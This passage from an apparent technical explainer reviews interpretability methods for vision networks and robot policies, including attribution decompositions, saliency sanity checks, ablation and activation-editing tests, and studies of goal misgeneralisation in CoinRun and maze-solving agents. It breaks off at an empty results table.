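Melander and colleagues computed the ResNet-50 credits mentioned earlier with a method called CODEC (short for contribution decomposition), which has four steps. The first is to choose one number to explain, here the score of the class that the network ranks first. The second is to compute integrated gradients for a hidden layer and add up the credits over positions, giving one number per channel per image. Over 50,000 photographs, this produces a table with a row per channel and a column per photograph. In the third step, a sparse autoencoder is used to look for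 modes, which are groups of channels that tend to receive credit together. The last step traces a mode back to the pixels it depends on.

The credits, already sparser than the responses in every layer, became sparser still with depth. The measure was the Hoyer index, whose usual form for n channels with values c is

sparsity = (√n − Σ|c| / √Σc²) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all channels have values of the same size and 1 if only one channel is nonzero. In the one-line policy, the responses of 0.5, 0.9 and 0 have an index of 0.51, while the credits of 1, 0 and 0 have an index of 1.

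The few channels that matter differ from class to class. When Melander and colleagues averaged the table over the photographs of each class, they needed more principal components to capture 95% of the variation in the credits than in the responses. A channel's positive and negative credits are less closely linked in the deeper layers of a classifier, so summing them hides less cancellation there. This may not hold for a policy with spatial softmax, in which the sign of a cell's credit depends on the cell's position.

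The autoencoder reconstructed credits and responses about equally well, with average R² values of 0.85 and 0.84, respectively. Modes built from credits matched the photographs' classes more closely than those built from responses, especially in the middle layers, even though the autoencoder received no class labels. The comparison is a little uneven because credits use the gradient of the top class's score, which already contains information about the class.

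The ablations are better evidence. For each of the 1,000 classes, Melander and colleagues found the best-matching mode and either removed its top channels or kept only those. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the chosen channels produced a network that could recognise the target class and little else. Across classes, erasing a class took fewer channels when they were chosen by credits rather than by responses. The advantage of removing the right channels rose sharply between the network's sixth and seventh blocks.

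Some of this advantage is built into the comparison, because attribution measured from a baseline of zero estimates what a channel adds compared with being off, and the ablation turns the channel off. But anyone deciding which channels to remove or retrain needs that estimate, and activations were a worse guide to it.

The clearest disagreement between what features detect and what they do came from ViT-B, a vision transformer. At the end of its blocks, modes built from activations matched the classes more closely than modes built from attributions. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the activation-based modes hurt other classes more than the class they matched. The strongest features there carried information about a class but counted against it. A person who labelled those features from their example images would identify the subject correctly but assume the opposite of their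 actual effect.

The method is fast enough to use on a robot's recordings. On one workstation graphics card, ten-step integrated gradients for all 16 blocks of the ResNet-50 took 293 milliseconds per image, compared with 93 for a version of gradient times activation. At that rate, integrated gradients take about 15 minutes for 3,000 frames, and training the autoencoder takes another 3 to 7 minutes per layer. Melander and colleagues built their modes from positive credits only, which makes sense for a class score. But when the output is a speed that is positive to the right, using only positive credits would discard everything that moves the arm left, so the negative credits should be added to the table as extra rows.

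### Weak paths or cancelling ones

A channel with a net credit near zero may have little influence on the head, or it may have two strong influences that cancel. Suppose the cup channel feeds two units in the head, one that speeds the arm up and one that slows it down. In one frame, the first unit adds 3 centimetres per second and the second subtracts 3. In another frame, both units are below their thresholds and output nothing. The cup channel's credit is zero in both frames. But if a reflection halves the slowing unit's effect in the first frame, the arm speeds up by 1.5 centimetres per second, while the same reflection has no effect in the second.

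To tell these apart, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, give a credit to every path through the network. A path is a chain with one unit from each layer. For a network with two hidden layers, the credit of the path from input x through units h₁ and h₂ to the output G is

credit of a path = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂h₂) · (∂h₂/∂h₁) · (∂h₁/∂x) · (dx/dα) dα

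where α again runs from the baseline to the actual input. The formula is integrated gradients with the chain rule written out and its terms kept separate. Adding up all the paths through a unit gives the unit's conductance, and adding up all the paths through a channel gives the channel's contribution in CODEC. The paths therefore divide a credit that the coarser methods report as a single number.

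Liu and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 units. They picked a first-layer unit that responds to images of the digit 3 but has almost no net effect on the score for "3". There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from that unit to the score. The positive and negative paths were about as strong as those to the scores for "8" and "9", on which the unit has a large net effect, but the paths to "3" cancelled each other out. In later layers, some units had no net effect because strong paths through them cancelled, and others because every path through them was weak.

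This unit was selected because it was active, was important on other images and had little correlation between response and credit. It shows that cancellation can produce a near-zero credit, but not how often it does. The convolutional example is a model of a mouse's retina with two hidden layers of 16 channels each, which gives 256 paths between channels. In this model too, the paths through one channel carried positive and negative effects that partly cancelled. Three of the 256 paths reproduced the pattern of light that drives the output cell at one moment, with a correlation of 0.95.

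Deep networks have far too many paths to list, so Liu and colleagues wrote a search that finds the strongest ones without visiting the rest. On a laptop, it handled a network with about 10²⁸ paths. The head of a robot policy may be small enough not to need this search. In the PR2 policy of Levine and colleagues, two layers of 40 units each separate the image coordinates from the torques, so only 1,600 paths lead from one coordinate to one torque. A short program can compute every path's contribution and total the positive and negative ones separately. If both totals are large, the contributions largely cancel, whereas two small totals mean that the coordinate hardly matters in that frame.

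### Example frames ranked by use

Credits can also improve the example frames. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* introduced relevance maximisation, which sorts images by a channel's credit for a chosen output instead of its response. The score of an image is either the sum of the channel's credits over all positions or the largest single one:

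score = Σ R(i, j) or score = max R(i, j)

R(i, j) is the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation passes to the channel at position (i, j). The argument for the method is that many things can excite a channel, and the network may use only some of them. Four invented frames show how the order can change for a robot's cup channel:

| Frame | Response | Credit for moving right |
|---|---|---|
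| Cup already in the gripper | 9 | 0 |
| Cup on a shelf behind the table | 7 | 0.1 |
| Cup on the right, gripper open | 4 | 0.9 |
| Red bowl on the right, gripper open | 3 | 0.8 |

The two frames with the strongest response contain cups that the arm isn't reaching for, while the two with the most credit show a cup and a bowl. The bowl is a warning that the arm will reach for other red objects too.

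A channel has a separate list for each output. In the paper's main example, a channel of the classifier VGG-16 detects fur, and its list for "dog" consists of the image patches in which fur counted most towards that label. For a robot arm, it makes sense to rank frames separately by the most positive credit for sideways speed, the most negative credit for sideways speed, and the credit for closing the gripper. If the lists show different objects, a single label won't describe the channel.

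Cropping is of little use in deep backbones with wide receptive fields, so the paper also offers an alternative. Setting the relevance of all other channels in a layer to zero restricts the backward pass to one channel and gives a heat map for it. Blurring the map and blacking out the pixels below a threshold, 40% of the maximum in one example, leaves only the part of the frame most relevant to that channel. Melander and colleagues did something similar with their modes. Two modes that matched the class "violin" picked out shiny wood and hands, among other things. Hands aren't part of a violin but often appear in images with one, much as a gripper does with a cup.

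Layer-wise relevance propagation saturates in a spatial softmax, so integrated gradients is a safer way to compute attributions for many robot policies. Ranking frames by attribution, with any method, leaves out every frame in which the channel responded to the wrong thing without affecting the policy's output. Only ranking frames by activation will reveal those mistakes, which may matter in the next policy trained from the same backbone.

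### Factorising responses or credits

When there are too many channels to inspect, matrix factorisation can reduce them to a few features, using either the responses or the credits. It keeps the features that account for most of its input, so the two can give different results. In the earlier example, the grain channel responds with 6, 5 and 4 in three cells and the cup channel with 0, 0 and 2. If the factorisation keeps only one direction, the best fit to these responses has a weight of 0.99 on grain and 0.11 on the cup, because the large table accounts for most of the responses. The credits were 0 for grain everywhere and 0, 0 and 0.68 for the cup, so the best fit to them is the cup channel alone.

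The same contrast appears in the CoinRun game agent. The first four of the 16 directions factorised from its responses correspond to a short wall, a long wall, the end of a platform, and a mixture of the velocity squares and the screen's left edge. The four directions factorised from credits for the value estimate correspond to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. Nearly all of these determine whether the agent survives and finishes the level. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the first four of 16 directions may differ from the four that a smaller factorisation would produce.

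With only four features, the credit became concentrated enough to read directly, as in the frame described earlier. In the final display, the researchers smoothed the credits over neighbouring positions so that the size of a coloured patch would reflect the strength of the credit, though this made its location somewhat less precise.

Factorising credits gives every frame equal weight, so an event that appears in one frame in a thousand barely influences the directions. "Understanding RL Vision" suggests this as one reason why much of the credit in unusual CoinRun frames fell outside all its features. For a robot, the frames of most interest are those showing near-collisions and dropped cups, so the sample should contain more of them than ordinary operation would supply.

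### Features of the data or of the computation

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, give a general argument against decomposing responses on their own. They distinguish features of the activations, which help to describe the statistics of a layer's responses, from features of the model, which its later computations use. A sparse autoencoder or factorisation that receives only responses will tend to find features of the activations, and the responses don't show which of these the model also uses.

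Three constructed examples show how patterns in a network's responses can differ from what the network uses. In the first, two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as independent, so the curve appears in the responses and plays no part in the computation. In the second, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, but a sparse autoencoder with four features will learn combinations such as "red square" and "blue circle", because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. In the third, ten units together approximate x², and the next layer reads a single combination of them. The other nine directions are by-products, but a decomposition of the responses does not favour the direction that the next layer reads.

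An ordinary robot policy can have a feature that detects something but doesn't affect the robot's actions. If a brighter lamp raises every value in a channel's activation map by the same amount, that rise may be the largest pattern in the recorded activations, and factorisation would give it a direction. But a spatial softmax produces the same output when all the values rise equally, so a head that gets the map only through this layer can't use the feature.

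Commenters accepted Apollo Research's examples more readily than its conclusion. One suggested testing the features afterwards, either by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected, or by repeating the decomposition on shuffled data or on a network with random weights. A feature that still appears with shuffled data or random weights is weak evidence of what the network learned. Another commenter pointed out that in the x² example, the gradients of the output with respect to the ten units all point along the combination that the next layer uses, so principal component analysis of the gradients finds the right direction immediately. Others defended the units' responses as a good place to start, since they contain all the information that the later layers receive, and argued that knowing that a network represents "red square" is useful even if it computes with "red"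 and "square".

Apollo Research answered that the last defence would equally justify studying the raw channels, and that using later layers to find the features concedes their point. They agreed that their case was "not a knockdown argument". They doubt that the basic version of any current method, including those that use gradients, handles all their examples, and one of them had found attribution-based training brittle in a related project. CODEC is some evidence that such training can be stable, because its modes changed little with the random seed and most other settings.

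For a convolutional backbone, the argument for checking what a feature does as well as what it detects is strongest when the policy was trained on few scenes. Recordings from one table contain many regularities irrelevant to controlling the arm, and decomposing the activations will produce features for these as well as for relevant objects, such as a cup. Activations are still the right starting point because they take little compute to analyze and don't require choosing a target output. A feature found this way should count as a candidate until its attribution or an experiment connects it to an action.

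### The coin that moved

Even a feature with a clear label and credit of the expected sign can mislead about an agent's goal. In the CoinRun agent, the coin feature responded to coins and received positive credit for the value estimate, which suggested that the agent was pursuing the coin. But in ordinary levels, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) put the coin in random places. The published agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles, and picked up the coin only when it ran into it by chance.

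They then applied the CoinRun researchers' own tools to the altered levels. The moved coin generally no longer received positive attribution. There had been one clear coin feature, but coins now appeared among the examples for several features, some of which also included buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one run, the value estimate rose far more when the agent neared the right wall than it ever did when the coin was in view.

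The behaviour has held up in later experiments. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the gap. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced both the failure and a remedy. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went for coins wherever they were. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), moving the coin in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal.

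Langosco and colleagues also measured what the value estimate depends on. Over 950 images from different stages of a level, the estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, even at the end. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value estimate had come to depend on the wall, while the action output favoured moving right. Someone who predicted the agent's behaviour from the value estimate would therefore have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall, even if they understood the estimate perfectly.

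The coin received credit at the end of ordinary levels in one agent, and removing it there changed nothing in another. The difference between the agents may fully explain these results, but both could also hold for a single agent. Suppose the value estimate is the coin response plus the wall response, capped at 1, and each response is 1 at the end of a level. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then gives each response a credit of 0.5, while deleting the coin leaves the estimate at 1. With such a value head, a coin moved away from the wall could lose its credit only if the detector responded less to it there.

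Jacob Hilton, one of the CoinRun researchers, raised the open question of whether it did in a reply to jbkjr and Langosco. The coin feature may have lost credit because it responded less, which would be a change in the backbone, or because the later layers gave its response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. He also noted two flaws in the comparison. First, the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game that lacked the velocity squares, so the images were unfamiliar in ways unrelated to the coin. Second, the credits and the features both came from the altered levels, so a coin feature with weaker credit might have dropped out of the selection.

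A cleaner test would keep the features from ordinary levels and use pairs of frames from the original game that differ only in the coin's position. For each frame, record the coin feature's response a at the coin and its credit c, and divide them to get the average gradient g = c / a. The loss of credit then splits exactly into two parts:

c₁ − c₂ = (a₁ − a₂) · (g₁ + g₂)/2 + (g₁ − g₂) · (a₁ + a₂)/2

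Subscript 1 refers to the coin at the wall and subscript 2 to the moved coin. The first term is the part due to the detector, and the second is the part due to the later layers. If the response fell from 2 to 1.5 and the average gradient from 0.03 to 0.004, the credit would fall from 0.06 to 0.006. The detector would account for 0.0085 of that loss and the later layers for 0.0455, or 84%.

The split is only a description, because the average gradient can depend on how strong the response is. A more direct test is to copy the coin feature's response from the first frame into the cell where the moved coin is, then run only the layers after it. If the value estimate rises, those layers still use the feature, and the problem was in detecting the coin. If it doesn't, they don't respond to a coin in that place, however clearly the backbone detects it.

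A robot might have the same problem if the cup always stood on a blue mat in the demonstrations it learned from. The equivalent pair is two camera frames with the arm in the same position, one with the cup on the mat and one with the cup on the bare table. The attribution target should be the arm's speed towards the cup, because a value estimate, if the policy has one, may depend on something else.

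## Testing an explanation by intervention

The test suggested above changes one thing inside the network, by copying the coin feature's response from one frame into another, and measures the effect on the output. Other tests change the weights, the pixels, the scene or a whole run of the task. It makes sense to do the quick tests first, because if a heat map fails a test that takes a few seconds, there is no need to spend a day testing it on the robot.

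### Randomising the weights

A heat map that explains a policy has to depend on what the policy has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by comparing a trained image classifier's heat maps before and after replacing its weights with random ones. The main version of the test randomises the layers cumulatively, from the output back towards the image. If the map stays the same throughout, it doesn't depend on the learned weights, like the output of an edge detector, and so can't explain anything the network learned.

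Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, had become popular for its crisp pictures, but it did not change even when all the weights were random. In integrated gradients computed on the pixels, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when signs were ignored, but with signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who plots only the magnitudes of the attributions may therefore fail to notice that the network has changed completely.

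*FedXCrop* (2026) applies the test to a classifier of crop diseases. SmoothGrad, one of its two methods, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The table gives the average rank correlation with the trained network's map over 40 images:

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
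| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* counts this as a partial failure for SmoothGrad, because its map hardly depends on the final layers, which turn features into an answer, but does depend on the layers below them. In a robot policy, a map like this would give some information about the backbone and very little about the head.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of comparing a trained network's maps with a random network's depends on the task, which limits what a pass or a fail can prove. If the image contains a single object, a random network may highlight it simply because nothing else is there, and the trained network is right to highlight it too. They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. The trained network's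 maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both photographs. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. If a robot's task involves a cup, its test frames should likewise contain another object that the policy ought to ignore.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to how the randomisation test is scored. The usual similarity score rises with the covariance of the maps from before and after randomisation. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different, and a method that returns only noise does very well. The paper also shows that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no weights in the layers above can make the grass affect the output. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry information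 past a randomised layer, so the network's outputs can remain similar, and then its explanation should too. Guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect.

Just before a spatial softmax layer, Grad-CAM's channel weights are rounding error. Randomizing the policy head's parameters changes that rounding error, so the map would probably change completely and pass the randomization test, even though it never contained any information about the policy.

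*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs, one that averages out noise by sampling and one that avoids the biased similarity scores. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the original test but leaves out the most criticised score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing the test necessary but not sufficient, though given the two objections, even the claim that it is necessary should be treated with caution. The test is good at catching a method that ignores the network altogether, whether by design or because of a bug, but it is a poor way to rank methods that do depend on the network.

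### Deleting the credited pixels

A deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those that score highest on the heat map, and runs the network after each step. If the heat map is right, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order. For game agents, researchers usually plot the probability of the chosen action and report the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

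An arm's action vector has no such probability, but the distance from the original action can take its place:

d(q) = ‖u(I_q) − u(I)‖

where I_q is the image without the top fraction q of its pixels and u the resulting action. A large area is then good for deletion. As with perturbation maps, the components need a common scale first.

What replaces the missing pixels affects the result. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a network called VisionMask to produce a heat map for each action of a game agent. On Super Mario Bros, they tried four ways of filling in the pixels outside the mask:

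| Fill | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Game background | 20.4 | 67.5 |
| Black | 16.8 | 51.7 |
| Average colour | 18.2 | 54.5 |
| Blur | 25.0 | 56.9 |

Filling the masked pixels with black gives the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. On a robot's table, a black patch may also look like a hole or a dark cup, and the arm may react to the patch instead of the loss of the original pixels. If the camera is fixed, a photograph of the same table without the masked object makes a better fill.

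The tests do not always separate good maps from bad ones. In a highway driving game, the deletion scores of all six methods that Zuo and colleagues compared lie between 19.8 and 20.9. In Super Mario Bros they range from 18.9 to 56.4, but the method with the best deletion score has a much lower insertion score than VisionMask. VisionMask has an advantage on insertion because its training rewards masks that preserve the agent's action when everything else is hidden, which is close to what insertion measures.

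Every comparison of saliency methods should include a random map, because without one the best method can look successful even if it scores worse than random. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) reports an insertion test on 1,000 states of each game. For Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random maps scored better than every real method.

### The zero that means "centre"

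To test a channel instead of an image region, one changes the channel's activations and leaves the image alone. The usual choice is to set them to zero, which suits a head that averages or flattens activation maps after a ReLU. Before a spatial softmax, however, zeroing the cup channel has the same effect on the head as moving the cup to the centre of the image, rather than hiding it, because an all-zero map gives the same coordinate as a cup at the centre.

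The policy from the discussion of baselines sets speed = 0.8 · (cup − gripper). With the gripper at −0.5 and the cup at 0.5, the speed is 0.8. Zeroing the cup's map lowers it to 0.4, which makes the cup appear to account for half the speed. If the cup is already at 0, zeroing its map changes nothing, and the experimenter might discard the feature that steers the arm.

Setting the map to another constant doesn't help, because adding the same value at every position doesn't change the softmax output. Replacing the map with its own average over positions, which some code calls mean ablation, has the same result because it also makes the map uniform. If a 1 by 1 convolution mixes the channels before the softmax, zeroing one backbone channel leaves the contributions of the others, so the coordinate may end up anywhere. Printing the coordinate before and after the ablation is a quick way to check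 its effect.

It is safer to replace the coordinate itself. One option is its average over many frames. Another is resampling, which copies the value from a randomly chosen frame and repeats this several times. Suppose the cup is at the centre and four other frames have it at −0.6, 0, 0.4 and 1, with an average of 0.2:

| Replacement | Cup coordinate | Speed | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | |
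| Map set to zero | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average coordinate | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Resampled coordinate | −0.6, 0, 0.4, 1 | −0.08, 0.40, 0.72, 1.20 | 0.40 on average |

Using the average coordinate has a milder form of the same fault. If the cup were at the average position, 0.2, replacing its position with the average would have no effect, while resampling would still change the speed by 0.40 on average (ignoring the signs of the changes, which would otherwise partly cancel). Resampling also uses only positions that occurred, whereas the average may be a position where no cup ever stood.

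Resampling can also produce combinations absent from the policy's training, such as a gripper that is just closing and a cup on the far side of the table. Drawing the replacements from the same stage of the task reduces such mismatches. Mean replacement needs only one extra run of the head per frame, so it is reasonable for a first pass over all the channels. Resampling can then be used on the channels that matter and on any that were expected to matter but don't.

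### Moving the cheese inside the network

Resampling can also test a label if the experimenter controls which frames the replacements come from. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

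One of the network's 15 convolutional layers, about halfway through, has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells. Mini and colleagues judged by eye that 11 of these channels respond where the cheese is. If the 11 channels carry the cheese's position and nothing else, replacing their activations with those from another maze should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should change the agent's choice when it is elsewhere.

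They checked this at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese had been elsewhere, and in 11% when it had been in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly, but not only, the cheese's position.

A broader measure gave the explanation weaker support. Averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with ones from mazes with cheese in a random place changed the action probabilities by 1.26%. The change was 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place, so about 70% of the effect did not depend on moving the cheese. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made little difference, as expected. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on actions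 in general. Averaging over all squares also dilutes the effect at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

Next, they wrote a false cheese position into the network by setting one activation in one channel to 5.5 and leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, though squares far from its usual route to the top right corner were harder to target. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to each target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

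Real cheese in the same squares attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese. More generally, inserting a response shows that the later layers react to a feature, but ordinary behaviour may depend on other features as well. The strength of the inserted response also matters, because a value that a camera image would never produce could change behaviour in a way that doesn't reflect how the network normally works. Mini and colleagues tuned their value of 5.5 by hand on one maze.

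Removing a response can change a network's behavior even when adding more of it does not, so a test in one direction can't replace a test in the other. Mini and colleagues subtracted one layer's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference during play made the agent much less likely to choose the cheese. In most examples, it behaved much as if the cheese were hidden. Adding an extra copy of the difference did not affect how often the agent went for the cheese.

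A later study found a different arrangement in Heist, a maze game in which the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The researchers ran the same route four times with a different object at its end each time. The same channels responded in every run, rather than a separate one for each object. Their average activations followed nearly parallel curves at different heights, and the agent's target seemed to depend on the level of activation.

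They tested this explanation by adding the same constant to every activation in the last convolutional layer. In a maze with four arms and no locks, the unmodified agent went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. With 4.8 added, it went to the green key in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. When they set the activations for three of the arms to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, apparently because negative activations mark places it has not yet visited. Most of the evidence comes from one saved version of one small network, and large offsets may redirect the agent through a mechanism it does not normally use.

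A search for one channel per object would have failed in Heist, and researchers who ablated channels one at a time might have concluded that the network had no targets. A robot that sorts several objects could have the same kind of code if its head flattens or averages the maps. A spatial softmax directly after the layer would remove that code.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Edits to activations have to be repeated at every step. An edit to the weights is permanent, and the edited policy then runs like any other. The CoinRun researchers used this to check the features they had found in layer 2b. For a feature with direction v, a list of one weight per channel, they built the matrix

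P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a cell's activations x by P subtracts the part that lies along v:

P x = x − v · (v · x) / ‖v‖²

They multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P at every position in the window. That layer then receives everything except the chosen feature.

In the earlier factorisation example, the cup's direction was (2, 1, 0) for the channels red, round and grain. Removing this direction from a cell at the cup's edge changes its activations from (2, 1, 3) to (0, 0, 3), so the cup disappears and the table stays. But the same edit changes a red sleeve's activations from (4, 0, 0) to (0.8, −1.6, 0). The sleeve loses most of its red, and its round activation becomes negative, which a ReLU layer cannot output. CoinRun's directions put nearly all their weight on one channel, so the edit was almost the same as deleting that channel's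 connections and was less prone to such side effects.

The researchers made one agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. They ran each on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
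| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly changed the rate of other failures. This is strong evidence that the feature's label is correct and that the feature affects the agent's actions. The researchers had found the feature through its attribution to the value estimate, which does not choose actions, so they had not yet linked it to the action output.

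The last row shows the result for an agent that cannot see buzzsaws. Such an agent still avoids many of them by luck, so 12.76% should be compared with 32.20%, not 100%. By that standard, the edit produced (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in ways the feature does not capture.

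The enemy edit was less selective. Failures from left-moving enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, but those from right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn around, so the agent may have overlooked an enemy moving left and hit it after it turned. The edit may also have damaged the detection of right-moving enemies. The failure counts can't distinguish between these explanations because they record only the enemy's direction at the time of collision.

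Both controls also apply to a robot. Counting failures by type shows whether an edit is specific, and hiding the real object shows how large the effect could have been. The problem described above applies too. If the edit gives every cell of a map the same value before a spatial softmax, the arm will reach for the centre of the image.

### Putting the claim to the scene

If a heat map is bright over a cup, someone might conclude that the robot uses the cup to guide its arm. Moving the cup tests this directly. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked for such tests in papers on game agents. They reviewed 90 papers and collected 46 claims based on heat maps from 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

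Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own with Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets the experimenter edit the game's state. After an edit, the image is still a normal game frame, unlike one with a blurred or blackened patch. For each claim, they first wrote down which object was bright in the saliency map, what the agent had supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow.

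In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and agents are known for digging a tunnel through it. The heat map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent aims there. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness at the tunnel became weaker to the left and stronger to the right. In mirrored scenes, it did not follow the tunnel. The brightness depended heavily on location, and the presence of a tunnel did not explain it.

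In the game Amidar, the agent walks along a grid of passages and avoids enemies. On the saliency map, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own figure. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, held it constant, reset it at intervals or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the score did affect its play. But the score's brightness on the map varied over time in nearly the same way as before, and changes in brightness were at most weakly correlated with changes in reward. The map highlighted the score, which mattered to the agent's play, but didn't indicate which changes to the score would reduce reward.

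The third claim, that the agent watches enemies close to it, came from looking at Amidar's heat maps. A simple count over 1,000 recorded frames was enough to reject it, because enemies' distance from the agent had no consistent link to their brightness on the maps. Moving the enemies didn't produce a link either.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their own Breakout test is weak because it measures whether the brightness moves with the tunnel, and a heat map can change while the policy is still following the same object. With a zero baseline, for example, the attribution to a cup's coordinate falls to zero when the cup reaches the centre of the image, even though the arm is still reaching for it. On a robot, it is therefore better to predict how an intervention will change the action than how it will change the heat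 map. For the policy with speed = 0.8 · (cup − gripper), moving the cup 0.25 to the left while the arm stays where it is should lower the speed by 0.2.

Changing only one thing is harder on a real table than in Toybox. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that changes both its target and something else of interest. Someone who moves the cup may also move its shadow or leave a hand in view. Moving the coin and changing the background for manipulation policies are also interventions, and they need the same care to change only one thing.

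### When the next image depends on the last action

Tests on a single frame don't measure how an intervention affects later frames. The policy's action moves the arm, which changes the next camera image, and the policy may then correct its mistake or make it worse. A large change in one action can therefore be harmless, while a small change can make the task fail if it persists.

Suppose the gripper is e centimetres off course and the policy removes a fifth of the error at each step, while a disturbance adds δ:

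e_next = 0.8 · e + δ

A single 1 cm disturbance shrinks to 0.11 cm after ten further steps, but a 0.1 cm disturbance repeated at every step builds up to 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 cm, where the correction balances it. If the grasp has to be accurate to 0.3 cm, it succeeds despite the large disturbance, provided that disturbance comes early enough, and fails with the small one. Credit assigned to single actions would rank the two disturbances in the wrong order.

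Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure the effect on the whole task instead. They studied the policy OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated manipulation tasks. Its four inputs are a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's state and a written instruction. Their method needs only the policy's inputs and the outcome of the task, so it would work equally well with a convolutional backbone.

The test starts with one successful run, which is divided into phases, usually four or five, wherever the arm's movement changes clearly. A block is one input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during the approach. The simulator then restarts from the same initial state and runs the task again with some blocks replaced, for example by an average image. The remaining inputs come from the new run, not the recording, so the effects of earlier replacements carry forward. The new run is scored as a success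 or a failure.

A block's credit is its Shapley value, here the average amount by which restoring the block raises the success rate:

credit of b = average of [V(S and b) − V(S)]

V is the expected success rate with only the listed blocks intact, and S is the set of blocks restored before b in a random order. Kim and Park average over 128 orders. With five phases and four inputs, this takes 128 · 21 = 2,688 runs for one task and one type of replacement, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a real arm.

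To check the credits, they replaced the highest-ranked blocks and measured how much success was lost, averaged over the top one to five blocks. They also kept only those blocks and measured how much success came back:

| Ranking | Success lost by replacing top blocks | Success regained with only top blocks |
|---|---|---|
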